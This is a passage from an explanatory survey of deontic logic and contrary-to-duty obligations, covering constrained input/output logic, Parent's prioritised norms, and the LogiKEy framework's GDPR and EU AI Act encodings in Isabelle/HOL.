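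However, this test depends on the order of the proof. Suppose you also ought to apologise for an unrelated reason. The duties combine if the proof uses this reason before the broken promise, but not if the broken promise comes first. Governatori and colleagues therefore give a second version of the test. They remove the violation, along with any rules that could derive it, and check whether the other obligation still follows. If it does, it is independent of the violation. They prove that computing the answers takes time polynomial in the size of the set of facts and rules, so the method should be practical for large regulations.

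The approaches compare as follows for a broken promise:

| Logic | Keep the promise? | Apologise? | Do both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDL, with the CTD norm as ¬k → Os | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System E | Yes | Only as a conditional obligation | No |
| I/O logic without constraints | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constrained I/O logic | No | Yes | No |
| The two 2017 I/O logics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Yes | Yes | No |

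The last two rows agree here, but they can differ when the link between the violation and the new duty is indirect. Suppose a regulation defines anyone who breaks a promise as "in default", and says that anyone in default ought to apologise. In defeasible deontic logic, the proof that you are in default uses the broken promise, so the duties still don't combine. But the 2017 rules check only for logical consistency. Being in default is consistent with keeping the promise, so the two duties combine and the pragmatic oddity returns. Whoever encodes the regulation could avoid this by mentioning the broken promise in the body of the norm, but they would have to notice the problem first.

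Defeasible deontic logic also handles exceptions. The 2017 logics can't, because in them a norm that holds in general also holds in every more specific situation. But rules in defeasible deontic logic can't have a disjunction as their conclusion. Suppose you ought to fight in the army or do alternative service, and you ought not to fight. Constrained I/O logic can represent both norms and derives that you ought to do alternative service.

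### Conflicts, violations and moral particularism

Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, adds priorities to constrained I/O logic so that it can handle conflicts and violations together. As before, the method finds the largest subsets of norms whose output is consistent with the constraints. It then discards any subset whose output is strictly contained in another's, and uses the priorities to choose among the rest. One subset is at least as good as another if, for every norm found only in the second, some norm found only in the first is at least as strong.

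Parent's main example, which Sergot suggested, is about chemotherapy. There are three norms, from strongest to weakest:

1. If the patient has chemotherapy, use a drug to keep their white blood cell count at a safe level.
2. Given the patient's data, give chemotherapy on schedule.
3. Given the patient's data, postpone chemotherapy.

Normally the doctor should follow the first two norms. But if the patient can't take the drug, keeping both would yield an obligation that contradicts the facts. The two largest subsets left are the second norm alone and the first and third norms together. The pair is preferred because it contains the strongest norm, so the doctor should postpone the treatment. This complies with the first norm, which requires the drug only if the patient has chemotherapy.

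John Horty's theory of reasons, which is based on default logic, gives the opposite answer. It adds norms step by step and discards the first norm because its conclusion contradicts the facts. The second norm can then override the third, so the doctor should go ahead.

Parent thinks the difference arises because Horty treats reasons for action like reasons for belief. If you believe that birds fly and learn that a particular bird doesn't, you have found an exception and can ignore the generalisation in that case. But if you can't meet a safety requirement, that may be a reason to avoid the action that triggers it.

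This is a fairly strong example, but it's the only one about obligations that Parent could find where the two theories disagree. Horty could also reply that his theory gives Parent's answer if we rewrite each norm as an unconditional command to make a conditional true. Parent objects that rewriting norms this way has strange consequences in other cases. Suppose you ought to wear a raincoat if it rains and your best suit if it doesn't. If your best suit is in the laundry, the rewritten norms imply that you ought to wear a raincoat whatever the weather.

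The paper's larger subject is moral particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy supports it by arguing that a reason in one case may not be a reason in another. For example, borrowing a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. Horty had replied that principles with exceptions can produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that we can do without principles.

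Parent agrees and argues that contrary-to-duty obligations are a second source of the pattern. Jones's duty to go is normally a reason to tell his neighbours he is coming. If he doesn't go, the duty remains in force but is no longer a reason to tell them. Since prioritised I/O logic derives this from a fixed list of norms, the change in reasons is compatible with having principles.

Parent has since applied this work to AI ethics, where some researchers appeal to particularism to argue that machines should acquire norms from the bottom up, by learning from cases. If Parent is right, the fact that reasons vary with context doesn't favour this approach over writing norms down, because a written list can produce the same variation. But his argument doesn't show that learning from cases would fail, and a machine might learn a list of norms and priorities that way.

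## LogiKEy and the data-protection example

LogiKEy is a framework for building and testing ethical reasoners, which are programs that judge whether an action complies with a set of norms. In the intended use, an autonomous system's planner proposes an action, and before the system carries it out, the ethical reasoner checks it against explicitly written norms and returns a verdict with an explanation. The planner can be of any kind, including a neural network, because the reasoner checks only the proposed action. The main LogiKEy paper, whose final version came out in 2020, gives the example of a smart home, which processes personal data around the clock and must comply with data-protection law.

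Benzmüller and colleagues divide the work into three layers:

1. **Logics:** choose a deontic logic, or a combination of logics, and automate it.
2. **Ethical and legal theories:** write a regulation or moral theory in that logic and test what follows from it.
3. **Applications:** build the result into a component that governs a real system.

The developer may have to return to an earlier layer to fix a problem found at a later one. For instance, if a regulation turns out to be inconsistent, the fault may lie in the logic.

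LogiKEy's first layer is meant to use logics that avoid explosion even when a system breaks its obligations, whether by accident or deliberately, rather than handle violations outside the logic with ad hoc measures. This makes sense because if a single violation made everything obligatory, the reasoner could no longer distinguish good proposals from bad ones, just when the system most needed supervision.

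### Encoding system E in higher-order logic

LogiKEy defines each deontic logic inside higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over functions and predicates as well as individuals. This avoids writing a new theorem prover for each logic, which would take a lot of work. A sentence of the deontic logic becomes a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. "Not A", for example, is the function that returns true at exactly the worlds where A returns false.

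For system E, the encoding adds a relation R, where R(w, v) means that w is at least as good as v. It then defines ○(B/A) as:

∀w ((A(w) ∧ ∀v (A(v) → R(w, v))) → B(w))

In words, B is true at every A-world that is at least as good as all the A-worlds. This uses the stricter of the two definitions of "best". The whole encoding takes about thirty lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs and helps people write them). Isabelle includes Sledgehammer, which calls external theorem provers, and Nitpick, which searches for models and countermodels. Both tools work on E without any built-in rules for obligations.

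The authors also prove that the encoding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in E if and only if its translation is valid in HOL. HOL is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it. This is a common worry, but the authors reply that it often isn't a problem in practice. Their largest test was the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations* that theorem provers helped reveal hidden issues in the argument.

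### The example and the results

The data-protection example is about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It has four statements:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully, for instance with the person's consent (Articles 5 and 6).
2. If the company has processed data unlawfully, it must erase the data without delay (Article 17).
3. If the company processes data lawfully, it must keep the data.
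4. The company has processed some data unlawfully.

In the 2020 version, the data is an item called d1, which belongs to a European named Peter. The example has the same structure as Chisholm's paradox, with lawful processing replacing going to help and keeping the data replacing telling the neighbours.

Statement 3 comes from a contract between the company and its customer, not from the GDPR. Without it, the statements would be consistent in SDL and would imply that the company ought to process the data lawfully and ought to erase it. The contradiction therefore comes from combining the GDPR with another source of obligations. This is realistic, since companies have to follow many sets of rules at once. The European Data Protection Board's *Process personal data lawfully* lists contractual obligations among the legal bases for processing, so the contract that requires the company to keep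 the data might also make the processing lawful.

*First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (Benzmüller and Parent, 2018) tested a simpler, propositional version of the example in SDL and in the logic of José Carmo and Andrew Jones. *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2018) tested it in input/output logic. The 2020 paper added quantifiers and used SDL and E. To check for explosion, the researchers also asked about an unrelated and obviously wrong act, killing the boss in 2018 and killing someone called Mary in 2020.

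| Logic | Year | Consistent? | Erase the data? | Keep the data? | Kill someone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDL | 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carmo and Jones | 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Input/output logic | 2018 | Not tested | Yes | No | No |
| SDL | 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System E | 2020 | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | No |

In the 2020 SDL run, Nitpick found no model and a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. Benzmüller and Parent had already warned that an SDL reasoner could become a "dangerously irrational entity" when given a contrary-to-duty scenario.

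In E, Nitpick found a model of the four statements and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary. The provers also searched for a contradiction but timed out, which proves nothing on its own. The model shows that the four statements are consistent, because statements that are all true in some model can't contradict each other.

### What the run in E establishes

The E run shows that a violation doesn't make everything obligatory. The published file for E doesn't test whether the company ought to erase d1, but one can derive the answer from the paper's definitions.

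Let p mean that the company processes d1 lawfully, and e that it erases d1. The file states that d1 belongs to Peter and that Peter is European in every possible world, so the GDPR always protects d1 and we can leave this condition out. The three norms become ○p, ○(e/¬p) and ○(¬e/p). Since deontic detachment is valid in E, the first and third together imply ○¬e. The company therefore has an unconditional obligation to keep d1, although it has processed d1 unlawfully. The opposite obligation, ○e, does not follow. It is false, for example, if the company processes d1 lawfully and keeps it in the best world, and processes d1 unlawfully and erases it in the second-best. Erasure is obligatory only given unlawful processing, and E has no factual detachment to remove that condition.

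Suppose the planner proposes to erase d1. If the ethical reasoner checks this proposal against the unconditional obligations, it will reject the erasure, even though the GDPR requires it. To get the right answer, the reasoner has to check the proposal against what is obligatory given that the company processed d1 unlawfully.

The agent also has to be careful about which other facts it includes. E doesn't carry an obligation over to more specific conditions, so nothing follows about what to do if the company processed d1 unlawfully and Peter has since moved house. A person or another part of the system has to decide which facts are relevant. The "detached ought" that Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent added to E in 2025 would help, since it can be used to derive an obligation to erase d1 from the fact that d1 was processed unlawfully. But the encoding would also have to state that erasing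 d1, not erasing it, and processing it lawfully are each possible.

The result also depends on the file asserting the violation only at the actual world, whereas it asserts Peter's nationality at every world. If it asserted the violation at every world too, the violation would be settled. As with Jones's failure to go, every unconditional obligation would then be true, including the obligation to kill Mary. Nitpick would still find a model, so a consistency check alone would not reveal the mistake.

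Switching from SDL to E is not enough either, because the E version also rewrites the norms. In the SDL file, the erasure norm is a material conditional, so the violation yields ○e by modus ponens. If we kept the SDL norms and changed only the logic, we could still derive both ○e and ○¬e in E, so killing Mary would again be obligatory.

### The 2018 runs

In 2018, Benzmüller and Parent did keep the norms the same and change only the logic. Carmo and Jones's logic doesn't rank worlds. It assigns to each condition a collection of propositions that are obligatory under that condition. Three of its original rules help to explain the results:

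1. Two obligations under the same condition combine, provided that it is possible to fulfil both under that condition.
2. An obligation carries over to a more specific condition, provided that it is still possible to fulfil it there.
3. If B is obligatory given A, then it is unconditionally obligatory that if A, then B.

Erasure is obligatory because the erasure norm is a material conditional, as in the later SDL file, and the company has processed the data unlawfully. SDL derives an obligation to keep the data by combining "process the data lawfully" with "if you process the data lawfully, keep it". Rule 1 allows this only if the company can comply with both, and none of the four statements implies that it can. The obligation to keep the data therefore fails in some models, but only in those where the company never keeps data that it has processed lawfully.

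This is a weak reason for rejecting the obligation to keep the data. Suppose we add the obvious fact that it is possible to process data lawfully and keep it. The original rules then give the following derivation:

1. By rule 1, the company ought to process the data lawfully and keep it.
2. By rule 2, this is still obligatory given that the company either erases the data or processes it lawfully and keeps it.
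3. By rule 3, it is unconditionally obligatory that if the company does either of these things, it processes the data lawfully and keeps it.
4. That conditional is true exactly when the company doesn't erase the data, so the company ought to keep the data.

The company now ought both to erase the data and to keep it. Explosion also returns, because rules 2 and 3 allow the same kind of weakening that defeated van Fraassen's restriction. The obligation to erase the data implies an obligation to erase the data or kill the boss. If it is possible to keep the data and kill the boss, this second obligation and the obligation to keep the data together make killing the boss obligatory. The 2018 run avoided this only because its premises left out ordinary facts about what is possible.

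Logicians have found other problems with these rules. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites a 2017 paper in which Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen showed that some of the logic's conditions conflict, and a revised version of the logic that Carmo and Jones published in 2022.

The input/output run used the norms (⊤, p), (¬p, e) and (p, ¬e), with ¬p as the input. Two provers showed within milliseconds that the data should be erased, a direct answer that E doesn't give, and Nitpick found countermodels to the other two queries. However, the run used the simplest kind of output, which also yields p. The result is a combined obligation to process the data lawfully and erase it, an instance of the pragmatic oddity. Feeding outputs back in as inputs would make everything obligatory, as in Chisholm's story. The paper also calls its encoding approximate, because it considered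 only three facts at a time instead of any number.

### How close the example is to the law

The GDPR has exceptions that the example leaves out. Under Article 17(3), the duty to erase does not apply where processing is necessary for certain purposes, such as freedom of expression, compliance with a legal obligation, or the defence of legal claims. Under Article 18(1)(b), if a company has processed a person's data unlawfully, that person can oppose erasure and ask the company to restrict its use of the data instead. If Peter does this, the company should not erase d1.

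In input/output logic, a norm still applies when we add facts to the input, so the company would still have to erase d1 after Peter's request, which is wrong. E gives no answer if the question mentions both the violation and Peter's request, and the wrong answer if it mentions only the violation. A better encoding would have to include the exceptions, and this would require a method for telling exceptions from violations, such as the one Parent proposed in 2026.

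The example is also tiny. Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues, in *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*, describe a much larger encoding called DAPRECO, which uses a version of input/output logic that can represent individual events and times:

| | LogiKEy example (2020) | DAPRECO |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | 3, of which 2 come from the GDPR | 271 |
| Permissions | None | 76 |
| Rules defining legal concepts and supporting other inferences | 1 | 619 |
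| Coverage of the GDPR | Parts of Articles 5, 6 and 17 | Most of it, but not Articles 51 to 76 |

The articles that DAPRECO omits deal with supervisory authorities, not with the companies that process data.

The many definitions show how much a program has to work out before it can apply a norm. Under one DAPRECO rule, processing is lawful if the person has consented to it for a specific purpose, but in the LogiKEy example, someone enters as a fact that the company processed d1 unlawfully. Robaldo and colleagues designed DAPRECO mainly for future programs that check compliance, so its size is a better guide to what such a program would need.

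### The EU AI Act and other recent uses

Work on LogiKEy's third layer had "just started" in 2020, according to *LogiKEy workbench* (Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues, 2020). *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) is also about logics and legal theories, and not yet about a working system. Lawniczak and Benzmüller read the act several times to find out which kinds of reasoning a program would need to apply it.

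The EU AI Act contains several contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, high-risk AI systems must comply with the act's requirements. Under Article 20, if a provider has reason to think that one of its systems doesn't comply, it must bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded this and a similar case in Carmo and Jones's logic. In both cases, the statements were consistent, Sledgehammer proved the intended conclusions, and Nitpick found countermodels to the wrong ones. They reused an existing encoding of the logic. If that encoding contains the original rules, adding facts about what is possible could cause the same problem as in the 2018 example.

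To give the case Chisholm's structure, they also added a norm that a provider must not take corrective action if its system complies. They acknowledge in a footnote that "need not" might be a better reading. With "need not", the four statements would be consistent even in SDL. As in the GDPR example, the contradiction depends on a norm that isn't in the regulation.

The act also raises problems that Chisholm's story doesn't:

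- **Beliefs:** the duty in Article 20 depends on what the provider has reason to believe. A provider could therefore have to act even though its system complies and nobody has violated anything.
- **Several agents:** under Article 36, if an organisation that assesses AI systems no longer meets its requirements, a public authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. One party commits the violation and another has the resulting duty.
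- **Time:** some duties arise because an organisation used to meet a requirement and no longer does.

Lawniczak and Benzmüller tried three ways of representing duties that belong to particular agents. The first was an existing logic of time, action and obligation, but Nitpick couldn't find a model of it, presumably because all its models are infinite. The other two were extensions of Carmo and Jones's logic. One gives each agent its own set of relations between worlds. It handled contrary-to-duty obligations well, but Nitpick found no model with more than two worlds. The other uses a single set of relations that takes the agent as a parameter, which makes it easier to describe groups of agents. There was trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations in this version, and Nitpick found no model with more than one world. These size limits are serious because even Chisholm's story has four combinations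 of going and telling. Lawniczak and Benzmüller left similar experiments with system E for future work.

Researchers have also begun to combine LogiKEy with language models. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) does this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Users can swap the logic the system uses, and the options include SDL and a dyadic logic for contrary-to-duty obligations. This could help with the GDPR example, where the choice of logic changes the answer, but someone would still have to check that the translation into logic puts the violation in the right place.

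LogiKEy has been used for longer in teaching. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, describe a course for students of computer science, mathematics and philosophy that uses Chisholm's paradox to motivate the move from standard to dyadic deontic logic. Students change an axiom and see at once whether a theorem still holds or a countermodel appears. Benzmüller and colleagues have taught the course three times, to small groups who chose to take it, and they present its benefits as their impressions, not findings from a controlled study.
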